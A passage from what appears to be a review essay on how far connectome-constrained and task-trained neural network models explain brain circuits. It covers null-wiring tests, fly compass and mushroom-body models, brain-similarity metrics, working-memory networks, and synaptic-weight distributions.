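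These findings are compatible because a trend across 50 networks can be real but too weak to show which of the best two clusters is better when they are 0.019 apart. When Liu recomputed the errors of the ten best published networks, they differed from the stored values by an average of 0.07, more than three times that gap. Liu also trained the real wiring from scratch for the full 250,000 steps and reached an error of 5.59, worse than most of the published networks. Liu reports that in FlyHack, a separate set of interventions on flyvis, conclusions about the mechanism of flyvis depended on which trained network the experimenter used.

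### What a few recordings can settle

A circuit of two neurons shows why wiring alone does not determine activity. Suppose A and B excite each other with a known weight of 1, and each multiplies its input by the same unknown gain. Activity is then multiplied by the gain at every step. With a gain of 0.9, 12% of the activity remains after 20 steps. With a gain of 1, it persists, and the circuit acts as a memory. With a gain of 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold over the same 20 steps. The activity differs in these three cases even though the connectome is the same. Recording A for two steps would reveal the gain, which could then be used to work out the activity of B.

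Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this situation for large networks. They use two model networks, a teacher that stands for the brain and a student. The student has exactly the same connections as the teacher but lacks the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. They train the student by adjusting those properties until it reproduces the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then test whether it predicts the activity of the rest.

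A student network given the connectome predicts the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance after training on only a small number of recorded ones. How many it needs depends not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it. If 10,000 neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, a few recordings can be enough to identify those patterns, and the connectome makes it possible to infer the activity of the other neurons. Without the connectome, the prediction fails because a student can match the recorded neurons while the others do almost anything. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most informative to record. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to two mapped circuits, one for movement in fly larvae and one for the sense of direction in adult flies.

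flyvis contains a practical example. Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the networks in which T4c preferred upward motion, as in real flies, and all of these had the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9 too. A measurement of one cell type had settled the question that task error could not.

The map also contributes more when connections are sparse. In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, then gave new networks the same connections without their strengths and trained them on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the responses of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was 0.38. When the copies also received noisy estimates of the strengths, it stayed above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. The 2024 memory network also had 10% of its possible connections,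 but this result doesn't support it. The copies were accurate because they had the same connections as the originals, whereas the memory network's connections were chosen at random.

In all of these tests, the teacher is a model network, so a student of the same kind can in principle match it perfectly. Neuroscientists lack this advantage because a real circuit has features that the student's equations leave out. Fitting the student to a few recordings might then yield the best of several wrong models.

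### Every synapse in a fly's brain

Whole-brain models show how much a modeller must still supply even when the map includes nearly every synapse. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes one of the largest, a spiking network with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, all from one female fly, connected to a simulated body. The network needed no training because every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with parameter values from an earlier published model. The map did not provide those values, which are assumptions about the cells.

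*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) simulates 139,248 neurons and lists every component that came from neither the connectome nor the earlier model. The list includes how to treat connections of fewer than five synapses, which synapses can learn, and how fast. The model leaves out some biology entirely. For example, certain neurons in the fly's smell system also excite one another through direct electrical coupling, which a network with only chemical synapses cannot represent.

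Modellers can also train every connection. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), the connectome determines only which neurons connect, and each connection has its own trainable weight. These networks learned tasks that included adding two numbers, such as 38 and 45. Flies don't do arithmetic, so a fly's wiring with free weights does not restrict a network to what flies do. Flyvis, with 734 parameters, is much more tightly constrained than a model with millions, though both can be called "connectome-constrained".

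Wang and colleagues (2026) have since used BrainTrace, the package whose online rule trained the 2024 memory network, to combine a whole-brain map with recorded activity. According to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, they applied the method to a spiking model constrained by FlyWire, a synapse-level map of an adult female fly's brain. They modelled the activity of brain regions in a resting fly and the correlations between regions.

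This is a much stronger anatomical constraint than a 10% connection probability. However, regional activity is an average over many neurons, so it would not change if two cells in the same region swapped firing patterns. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result concerns recordings of single neurons, so it does not show that regional averages would determine what each cell does. The fit also does not bear on premise 2, because a resting fly is not performing a memory task.

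### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

If a connectome matters to what a model does, a model with the real wiring should outperform one with null wiring, which is a shuffled map that keeps some statistics of the original. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily this comparison can go wrong. With flyvis, a network with the real map seemed to learn much faster than one with a random map, but both had started with parameters already trained on the real map. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 for the real map and 0.698 for the random one. When both networks started from the same random parameters, the difference shrank to 0.002, in favour of the random network.

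Dhiman then used a stricter null model that preserves how many inputs and outputs each neuron has, and the real map's remaining advantage, lower overall activity, disappeared as well. These comparisons cover only the first five or ten steps of training, while the original networks were trained for about 250,000. They show that the early advantage came from the starting point and the choice of null model, but they do not rule out a benefit that appears later.

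Liu generalizes the problem. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured quantities until the real wiring works, then test the null wiring with the same settings, which is unfair to the null wiring. For example, if the two wirings are equally good and each works at a random half of all possible settings, keeping only settings at which the real wiring works means that it succeeds every time and the null wiring only half the time. Liu proves that this kind of selection favours the real wiring whenever the two are equally good, and compares it with tuning each wiring separately, either without restrictions or using only settings that agree with independent measurements.

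Liu's main example is the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns which odours predict reward or punishment. Odours activate a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells, and learning weakens their synapses onto output neurons that drive approach or avoidance. The model used FlyWire synapse counts and learned 60 odours in sequence. Its score was how accurately it remembered them at the end. The null wiring swapped output connections between Kenyon cells of different subtypes. The table shows the real wiring's score minus the null's, for this null and some others. The head-direction circuit, which tracks which way the fly is facing, has its own memory score.

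| What the null wiring shuffles | Settings tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells' output connections | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Reward and punishment signals in the mushroom body | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Connections of the cells that shift the heading | +0.37 | +0.18 | no measurement available |
| Outputs of the inhibitory cells in the heading circuit | +0.42 | +0.13 | no measurement available |

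The reversal in the top row depends on one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. Memory gets worse as this share rises with the real wiring, but hardly changes with the shuffled wiring, because shuffling removes the differences between subtypes. Tuning until the real wiring works therefore selects a low share. But α′β′ cells are reportedly the most excitable Kenyon cells, so they should make up more of the active cells than their 17.7% share of the population. When the share is kept above 17.7%, memory is better with the shuffled wiring.

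Imaging experiments imply an α′β′ share of about 44%. When Liu tested shares around that value, the real-wiring model learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings and remembered odours at close to chance, while the shuffled version learned adequately at about a third of them. Real flies learn odours well with the real wiring, so either the model is missing something or one of the numbers is wrong. This is a sobering result for premise 1, because the model had the right synapse counts throughout and still failed near the measured α′β′ share, the one setting that biologists could check against data.

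### A circuit that holds a heading

The head-direction circuit is the closest thing in the fly to a mapped working-memory circuit. Its EPG neurons form a ring, and each position on the ring corresponds to a heading. At any moment one part of the ring is active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness, so the fly retains its heading. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor. It works like the steady firing described earlier for the left and right lights, but it has a continuous range of stable states, while the mouse needs only two. Cells called PEN shift the bump during a turn, and inhibitory Δ7 cells suppress the rest of the ring.

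The wiring fits this function well. Liu cites work by Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) that derives ring-attractor dynamics from the circuit's connections. In Liu's 155-neuron model, the real wiring held a bump at 42% of 400 settings of the unmeasured quantities, compared with 10% when PEN connections were shuffled and 5% when Δ7 outputs were shuffled. No setting worked when Liu rewired the whole circuit and preserved only each neuron's number of connections. The real wiring also did better when Liu tuned each wiring separately. Liu could not apply the test with measured limits here, so the conclusion rests on two of the three comparisons. Some of the real wiring's apparent advantage also comes from biased selection. When Liu labelled one Δ7 shuffle "real" and tuned on it, it gained a spurious advantage of 0.18 over other shuffles.

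Whether the memory needs the real wiring depends on how much else the modeller can adjust. Liu varied only six quantities, which applied to the whole circuit or to large groups of cells. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks on the same circuit, in some cases with a separate gain for every neuron. With that much freedom, networks with shuffled wiring could also hold a heading, though their activity lay on a distorted loop rather than a round ring. In an earlier study by Yad, the real wiring beat 24 of 30 shuffled versions that preserved each neuron's number of connections, but 24 was too few to establish an advantage.

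Yad and Nabila mainly asked whether it matters which map a modeller uses. They collected nine versions of the circuit, four from different flies and five from those same flies with one reconstruction step changed, such as the synapse-detection software. On their measure of distance between maps, changing the synapse detector for one fly moved the map by 0.084 to 0.090, while the smallest distance between two different flies was 0.108. Much of the apparent difference between flies could therefore be measurement error.

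Networks trained on each of the four flies' maps held a heading with errors between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees after 40 time steps, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. When Yad and Nabila then changed all the weights by 1%, the errors rose to between 10 and 28 degrees.

The two-neuron loop explains most of this. To hold a value without input, a network needs a pattern of activity that neither shrinks nor grows, so each step must multiply it by almost exactly 1. In the trained networks, the median multiplier was between 0.998 and 1.014. At 0.99, a stored signal would lose a third of its size after 40 steps, and at 1.01 it would grow by half. Training found values that balance the circuit very precisely, and any small change upsets the balance.

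As a result, the trained values did not carry over from one map to another. When Yad and Nabila moved a network's parameters to a different fly's wiring, the median error was between 82 and 92 degrees, no better than guessing. Even moving them to a second map of the *same* fly, which differed only in keeping some weak connections that the first had filtered out, raised the error to between 13 and 74 degrees. Training with noise made networks more robust but less precise. Yad and Nabila then refitted about 30 numbers in the noise-trained networks, one for each cell type. This nearly repaired the damage from filtering, cutting the median error from 45 degrees to 8. The error fell only from 83 to 61 degrees after a change of synapse detector, and from 88 to 57 after a change of fly.

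Real flies tolerate far larger differences, since each fly has its own wiring and still has a working compass. Yad and Nabila point to earlier work by Biswas and colleagues, who could turn all four flies' maps into ring attractors by rescaling a few cell types separately for each map. So every fly's wiring can support the memory, but only with settings that suit that fly. The fly's compass is also less exact than those of the trained networks. In recordings from 15 flies, the bump wandered from the true heading in darkness, and over 40 seconds the mean squared error grew about eight times as much as with a bright landmark in view. A fly may therefore use a rougher and more robust mechanism than the finely balanced one that training finds, even when the model has the fly's own connections.

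## What agreement with recorded activity shows

Wang and colleagues did not compare their memory network with recordings from an animal, but other modellers have made such comparisons, several with networks that hold a cue in memory. Their results are relevant to premise 3, that the model's activity resembles the brain's. They are also relevant to premise 2, that the model has learned the brain's task, because recordings can show that an animal handles the task differently from a network that gives the same answers.

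### What each measure leaves out

The simplest comparison is between two histograms of neurons' average firing rates, one for the model and one for the brain. In the cortex this histogram is roughly log-normal, with many slow neurons and a few very fast ones. It doesn't show when a neuron fires or what makes it fire, and a network can have the right histogram before it has learned anything. *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections* (Kim, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) starts with spiking neurons joined at random by strong synapses, so that excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Such networks fire irregularly, at widely varying rates, with or without training. A match in firing rates is therefore evidence about a network's general state, but little evidence about its task.

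A neuron's timescale is a measure of how long its activity stays correlated with itself. To estimate it, the modeller counts spikes in short time bins, correlates the counts at different lags, and fits a curve of the form e^(−lag/τ), where τ is the timescale. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the correlation falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 milliseconds. Two neurons with the same τ may still prefer opposite cues, or respond to neither cue.

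Regression measures how well the model's units predict each recorded neuron's activity. The modeller presents the same stimuli to the model and the brain, fits a weighted sum of model units to the neuron's responses on some trials, and tests the prediction on others. The usual score, R², is the share of the variance in the neuron's responses that the prediction accounts for. This score doesn't penalize model activity that is absent from the brain, so a model with thousands of units can score well even if only a small part of its activity resembles the neuron's.

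Representational similarity does not require any pairing of neurons. For every pair of conditions, the modeller measures how alike the two patterns of activity are within the model, does the same within the brain, and compares the two tables. One popular version is centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the activity of the two systems, with a row for each condition, a column for each neuron, and each neuron's mean subtracted. Each entry of XXᵀ is the similarity between the first system's activity in two conditions, and YYᵀ holds the same similarities for the second system. The formula multiplies these two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and scales the total so that identical tables score 1. The score does not measure how one pattern of activity leads to the next.

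Two networks show how far these measures can disagree. Each has two neurons, A and B, and stores whether a light was on the left or the right. The table gives the neurons' firing rates in spikes per second.

| Light and moment in the delay | Steady network (A, B) | Switching network (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, early | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Left, late | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Right, early | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
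| Right, late | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

In both networks, every neuron averages 5 spikes per second and is silent half the time, so the firing-rate histograms are identical. But "left, early" has the same activity pattern as "left, late" in the steady network and the same pattern as "right, late" in the switching one. The CKA between the two networks is 0, and a regression from one to the other explains none of the variance. Both networks can do the task if the delay length is fixed.

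A high score on a more demanding measure can also mislead. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it until it scored close to the maximum against recordings from monkeys. They then trained a decoder, a simple classifier, to predict the experimental condition from the adjusted noise. With CKA and some forms of regression, the noise could score almost perfectly and still lack task information that was present in the neurons.

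This happens because these measures give the most weight to the signals that vary most. Suppose a recording contains a large signal with a variance of 9 that is unrelated to the cue, and a small signal with a variance of 1 that carries the cue. A model that reproduces only the large signal has an R² of 0.90 and a CKA of 0.99, even though its activity carries no information about the cue. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of activity patterns to fit the other and bases its score on the angle that remains, gives the same model about 0.80. Cloos and colleagues found that angular Procrustes picks up the smaller signals much earlier than CKA does.

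No single score indicates a good match for every dataset either. Artificial data carried most of the task information at a Procrustes score of about 0.5 for one set of prefrontal recordings, but only at more than 0.8 for recordings from another frontal area. Cloos and colleagues also compared task-trained recurrent networks with two sets of monkey recordings, and found that which networks were most like the brain depended on the similarity measure. A claim that a model matches the brain therefore means little without the measure, the dataset and a baseline.

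### Memory networks beside recordings

A 2021 study compared the timescales of neural activity in trained spiking networks and in monkeys. The modellers trained 40 networks of 200 neurons each to report whether two stimuli, 0.75 seconds apart, were the same. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex of four monkeys that had learned similar tasks with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The median timescale was 122 milliseconds in the trained networks and 109 in the monkeys, compared with 7 in untrained networks and 43 in networks trained on a version of the task that needed no memory.

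To find the source of the long timescales, the modellers randomly rewired each of the four types of connection among excitatory and inhibitory neurons in turn. Only rewiring the inhibitory-to-inhibitory connections shortened the timescales significantly. The inhibitory neurons had formed two groups with opposite preferences, each strongly suppressing the other. After a cue, the more active group silences the other, which frees the excitatory neurons on its own side from inhibition, and these keep the group active. Strengthening the inhibitory-to-inhibitory connections by 30% improved memory in 26 networks that had learned the task poorly.

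This is a mechanism, which the 2024 network does not offer, but the evidence for it comes from the model. The monkey recordings contain no measurements of inhibitory connections. Training on the memory task produced the long timescales in the networks, but the monkeys' timescales were already about as long before they learned the task, when they only had to keep looking at a fixed point. After the monkeys learned it, neurons with long timescales carried more information about the cue during the delay. The modellers infer that prefrontal cortex has strong inhibition from the start, and that learning mainly changes its inputs. That may be right, but timescales that stayed much the same while the monkeys learned the task are weak evidence about how the monkeys do it.

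Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, tested whether a memory needs synapses that change briefly during a trial. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of one monkey with 256 electrodes. The monkey saw an object, waited one to four seconds, and then picked the same object from a set. On half the trials, a distracting object appeared in the middle of the delay. The monkey chose correctly about 99% of the time. A decoder could identify the object from neural firing for about a second after the object disappeared, but its accuracy fell steadily towards chance from the start of the delay.

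They then trained about 2,000 non-spiking networks on the same task. Some had fixed synapses, some had synapses that changed during a trial, and some were standard machine-learning designs not meant to be biologically realistic. In the fixed-synapse networks, the decoder could identify the object from the units' activity throughout the delay. In the networks with changing synapses, its accuracy dropped, as it had in the monkey, but a decoder that used the synaptic strengths could still identify the object.

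Kozachkov and colleagues scored each network by how closely its decoder accuracy over time correlated with the monkey's. Networks with changing synapses scored higher across a wide range of training settings, even when the decoder used only a fraction of a network's units. However, the score doesn't capture how far accuracy falls, because correlation depends only on the shape of the curves. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30% at three moments correlate perfectly with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, though the first network has lost most of the information in its firing and the second has lost very little.

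The curve also shows when information about the cue disappears from the recorded firing, but not where it is held afterwards. Nobody measured the monkey's synapses during the task. A slow current inside each neuron, like the one in the 2024 network, might produce a similar curve, and so might firing in a brain area without electrodes. The recordings do count against a model in which the recorded neurons hold the object by firing steadily. They favour changing synapses over the alternatives that Kozachkov and colleagues trained, but a brain could use many other mechanisms.

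The networks with changing synapses could also do the task after losing up to half their connections, while fixed-synapse networks failed after losing 10 to 20%. The machine-learning designs were even more robust, but their activity was almost always less like the monkey's. Evidence that a network is robust is therefore not evidence that it resembles the brain, or vice versa.

Later evidence makes it less plausible that working memory relies on either firing alone or synapses alone. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, a 2024 recording study, supports a role for firing that carries the cue intermittently. It also cites findings of persistent, cue-specific firing in many brain structures and in several species, including humans. Recordings from one monkey's prefrontal cortex therefore cannot establish how the brain maintains working memory in general.

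Kim, Finkelstein and colleagues trained their spiking network directly on recordings. Mice licked to the right if the experimenters had used light to stimulate a touch area of their cortex, and to the left if not. The experimenters recorded from 1,824 probable excitatory neurons and 306 probable inhibitory ones in the motor cortex. The modellers kept the network's strong random connections fixed and added a much smaller number of trainable synapses. They trained these synapses so that 36% of the network's neurons, all excitatory, reproduced the average firing of recorded excitatory cells during the delay.

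The match in the trained neurons shows only that training succeeded. The network's inhibitory neurons are the real test, because the modellers did not train any of them. Their main patterns of activity were almost identical to those of the recorded inhibitory cells. The modellers also paired each recorded inhibitory cell with the most similar model neuron, both in the trained network and in an untrained control. The pairs agreed significantly better in the trained network. In networks with weaker coupling, the trained activity did not spread to the other neurons.

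The held-out cells and the control make this design better than a comparison without them, and the result supports the modellers' conclusion that strongly connected cortex can spread activity learned by a subset of its neurons. It is limited evidence about memory. Inhibitory cells in this area behave much like their excitatory neighbours, so they are not a very independent test. The network also learned to reproduce activity rather than to choose a side, so it does not satisfy premise 2. Its trainable connections came from randomly chosen neurons, and the comparison does not show that a mouse uses the same connections.

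### Mistaking a chain for a loop

Matching recorded activity would identify the mechanism if different mechanisms always produced recognizably different recordings. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this with two simulated circuits. Both add up an input over time and remember the total, much as a mouse has to add up cues.

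The two circuits store the total differently. One is a line attractor, which works like the ring attractor in the fly's compass but stores a position on a line instead of a circle. The other is a feedforward chain, which works like the sequences described earlier. No activity pattern in the chain sustains itself, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel down it.

The modellers "recorded" 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted the recordings with a model of five variables whose future values depend linearly on their present ones. It reproduced both recordings very well. They then applied a published test for line attractors, which scores the fitted model by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its two longest timescales. Other researchers had treated a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both circuits scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in the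 fitted model lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, even though the chain itself has no such slow pattern.

The error comes from the size of the fitted model. A chain with 100 stages can hold a signal for roughly 100 times as long as one neuron can. A model with five variables cannot represent that many stages, so it can hold the signal that long only through a pattern that decays very slowly. The fitted model therefore represents the chain as a loop. Qian and colleagues show that circuits with symmetric connections, including real line attractors, do not cause this mistake, but the experimenter does not know in advance which kind of circuit the animal has.

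This result differs from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recorded neurons can be enough to predict the rest, because their student network had the teacher's exact connectome. Those connections would have revealed the chain immediately, but the small model here had only the recordings. Recording more neurons would also help. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), a reconstruction of a circuit's hidden dynamics from a very sparse sample can be very inaccurate even when the form of the equations is known, and large recordings reduce the error. But the largest recordings today capture tens of thousands of neurons, a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits.

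Even for a single neuron, a model can match activity without capturing its cause. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) describes models trained on current and voltage from the classic equations for a spiking neuron, and concludes that recovering the neuron's hidden states does not guarantee that a model has learned the mechanism that produces them.

### Equal scores in visual cortex

Vision research allows more direct comparisons between models because the recordings are larger and many models are tested on the same data. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight models to predict activity in the primary visual cortex of three mice as they ran freely around an arena. The models shared the same training data and objective and differed only in the part that processes the image.

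Two of the models predicted the recordings almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and were about equally good at supporting the detection of a faint target. But when Lima and colleagues trained a simple decoder to identify which of eight orientations a grating had, it was right 78% of the time with the first model and 61% with the second. The second model predicted the recordings slightly better but carried less accessible information about orientation, one of the properties this part of the brain is best known for.

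Across all eight models in the study, those with higher prediction scores tended to carry more accessible information, with a correlation of 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for the faint target. Prediction scores are therefore useful for separating good models from poor ones, but they are a poor guide to choosing between two good models, which is the choice that matters for identifying a mechanism. A decoder's success also doesn't show that a model uses the decoded information, only that the information is present.

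*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares vision models with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same photographs. In some cases, trained networks and untrained networks with random weights predicted the scans about equally well but captured different components of the brain's response. When that happens, the prediction score cannot be evidence for anything the trained network has learned.

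The score can also vary while a model's function stays the same. Brain-Score is a widely used ranking of models by how well they predict neural responses. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues took their method for changing a network's weights without changing its output, described earlier, and applied it to vision networks. They used the Brain-Score test based on 168 recording sites in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex and 3,200 images of objects. One network's score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719 as its weights changed. That range of 0.101 is larger than the spread of 0.075 across all the models they compared, and 0.719 is higher than any trained model's score. A lead of a few hundredths in the ranking could therefore come from differences that don't affect what the network does.

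### Does a harder task leave fewer mechanisms?

The contravariance argument predicts that these ambiguities should shrink as tasks get harder, because fewer solutions will work. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on 3,400 networks of non-spiking units. They used four tasks, including one in which the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger. For each version of a task they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, stopped them at similar levels of error, and measured how much they differed in three respects:

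- For behaviour, they doubled the delay or the length of the trial and measured how widely the networks' errors varied.
- For dynamics, they fitted each network with a rule that predicts its next state from its current one, then measured how far apart the rules were after the best possible rotation.
- For weights, they renumbered the units of one network to bring its connections as close as possible to another's, and measured the difference that remained.

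The table gives the effect of the four factors they varied.

| Change to the task or network | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes the network's responses more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favour few or simply structured connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

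The top row supports the contravariance argument for dynamics but contradicts a simple extension of it to wiring. Lengthening the delay in the two-pulse task, like other ways of making a task harder, made the networks' activity more similar and their connections less similar. An activity match on a demanding memory task is therefore better evidence of shared dynamics than a match on an easy one, but it may be weaker evidence about the individual connections. The larger distance between weights means that a modeller cannot infer the brain's connections from a network that has the right dynamics. It does not prove that the networks use different mechanisms, since some changes in weights have almost no effect on what a network does.

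Huang, Singh and colleagues compared the networks' dynamics because two recurrent networks can have similar representations and still compute in different ways. When they compared representations instead, the four factors did not have the same effects. A study that measures only representational similarity may therefore miss the differences between networks and the benefit of a harder task.

In a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks and penalties on connections to researchers looking for mechanisms that networks share. This is sensible advice for getting consistent models, but networks can agree with one another and all differ from the animal, so their agreement isn't enough to support a claim about the brain. The experiment also measures average distances between networks, not the number of distinct mechanisms, and tasks with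 several qualitatively different solutions are left for future work.

### A fish whose circuit is known

With a real animal, nobody can check whether the model that predicts best has the right circuit. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, instead used a simulated zebrafish larva with a circuit whose every connection is known. The circuit turns moving patterns seen by the two eyes into swimming and turning. The researchers recorded 36 units while the fish saw four combinations of motion, and held out one combination as a test.

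A search program guided by a language model wrote and improved hundreds of candidate models, scoring them by how well they predicted activity under the three familiar combinations. The best one had just over a tenth of the error of the best standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply when the fish saw the fourth combination. It also had the wrong circuit, because one group of neurons mostly drove itself through connections that do not exist in the fish, where that group gets its activity from an earlier stage of visual processing.

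The researchers then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist but not how strong they are. The best model from this search performed far better on the new combination of motion. Its error in the effective strength of connections was more than 30 times smaller, and it correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, as well as their relative strengths. Part of this improvement came from the diagram, which had ruled out the false connections in advance, but the search found the signs and strengths from activity.

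In another test, Lueckmann and colleagues removed the visual input from the fish's own circuit and used the circuit to forecast activity. It did worse than a constant forecast of average activity, because the circuit falls silent without input. Ranking models by prediction error can therefore place a correct mechanism below a trivial one if the experimenter has left out something that drives the animal. In a memory experiment, the missing input could be a movement, a reward or a signal from an area that nobody recorded.

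The simulated fish is a favourable case because it has few units, all of them recorded, and the data are clean. This makes the best predictor's failure more striking, but it also means the wiring diagram may not work as well in real tissue. Its success here still agrees with the evidence from the fly's visual system (flyvis) that we can learn much more from activity and a neuron-level map together than from either alone.

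### The debate over prediction and explanation

Neuroscientists now disagree about the same issue on a larger scale. Foundation models of the brain are large networks trained on large amounts of neural recordings, as language models are trained on text. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that successfully predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

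The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that neural foundation models can learn from different animals, related brain areas and similar tasks, and then predict new activity. This suggests that brains share regularities, comparable to the characters and grammar of a language. If so, a model that has captured them contains information about brains in general. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues more cautiously that researchers can learn from pretrained AI models by perturbing and modifying them, as biologists do with laboratory animals, even though nobody built these models to explain the brain.

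Sceptics reply that an explanation has to be simpler than the data and apply more widely. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Ellie Pavlick objects that "You can't explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the drift-diffusion model as an example of an explanation that meets the sceptics' standard. The model describes a decision as noisy evidence accumulating to a threshold. Psychologists developed it to explain people's choices, and it later explained why certain neurons fire increasingly fast before a decision. A system that has only memorized which outputs follow which inputs could not be extended from choices to neurons in this way.

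The dispute about the body is over what a model has to include. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes how a brain works. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* calls for models in which brain, body and environment act on one another in a closed loop. This could matter for memory in the maze task, because a mouse's own running changes what it sees next, and movement signals reach the area from which Morcos and Harvey recorded. A mouse might use its posture or its path through the maze to help it remember a side. The 2024 network could not learn such a strategy, because its input on each trial is the same whatever it does.

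Both camps could accept a stricter kind of prediction as evidence. A model that generalizes to new animals has found a regularity, but that regularity may lie in the stimuli or the behaviour rather than in the circuit. Results from the simulated fish and from real animals suggest that prediction is more informative when the test differs from anything in the training data. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. When researchers used each model to design images that should push a neuron's firing to a chosen level, and showed those images to monkeys, some models performed better than others.

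## What agreement with synaptic-weight distributions shows

Premise 3 also covers synaptic weights. For example, the 2024 memory-network paper presented the histograms of the network's trained weights as a similarity to biology. But a histogram leaves out which neurons each connection joins, and several processes unrelated to memory produce the same shapes. So even though a circuit consists of connections, matching weight histograms may not be better evidence about it than matching activity.

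### Measuring a connection

In a paired recording, a physiologist attaches a fine glass electrode to each of two neurons in a living slice of brain, makes one neuron fire, and measures the voltage change in the other. For an excitatory connection, the peak of this change is the usual measure of synaptic weight. Recording from more neurons at once tests more connections, because n neurons have n(n − 1) possible ones, or 12 for four neurons and 56 for eight (*Multimodal Nature of the Single-cell Primate Brain Atlas*, 2024). Song, Sjöström and colleagues made several hundred recordings from four neurons at a time in rat visual cortex (*Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, 2005), and the weights they measured roughly followed a log-normal distribution.

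*How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) describes paired recordings as the gold standard but notes that they usually capture only one or a few connections onto the same cell. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse and human cortex* (2018) cites an estimate that slicing the tissue cuts nearly half of the connections. The size of the voltage change a connection produces also depends on temperature and calcium level, as *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (2023) explains, so two laboratories can measure different weights for the same kind of connection.

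An electron microscope can image thousands of synapses in one block of tissue, but it shows their size, not their electrical effect. For excitatory synapses, anatomists usually measure the spine that the synapse sits on, or the dense patch of membrane that receives the signal. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses in the Juvenile Rat Somatosensory Cortex* (2018) reports that larger synapses tend to have more receptors and a higher probability of releasing transmitter. It is less certain how closely size is related to strength, and *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* (2017) reports that the relationship is still poorly understood in the cat.

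A paired recording measures a whole connection, which may consist of several synapses, while the microscope measures each synapse separately. A model weight usually stands for a whole connection, so a modeller who compares it with the size of single spines needs to account for connections that have several synapses.

### Half-normal and log-normal weights

A half-normal distribution is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, the shape that the 2024 memory network's weights had before training. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, has a longer tail of strong synapses. If z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, then

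half-normal: w = σ|z|

log-normal: w = e^(μ + σz)

where σ sets the spread and μ sets the log-normal's median. The table compares a half-normal with a log-normal that has the same median and a σ of 1.

| | Half-normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights below a fifth of the median | 11% | 5% |
| Weights above five times the median | Less than 0.1% | 5% |
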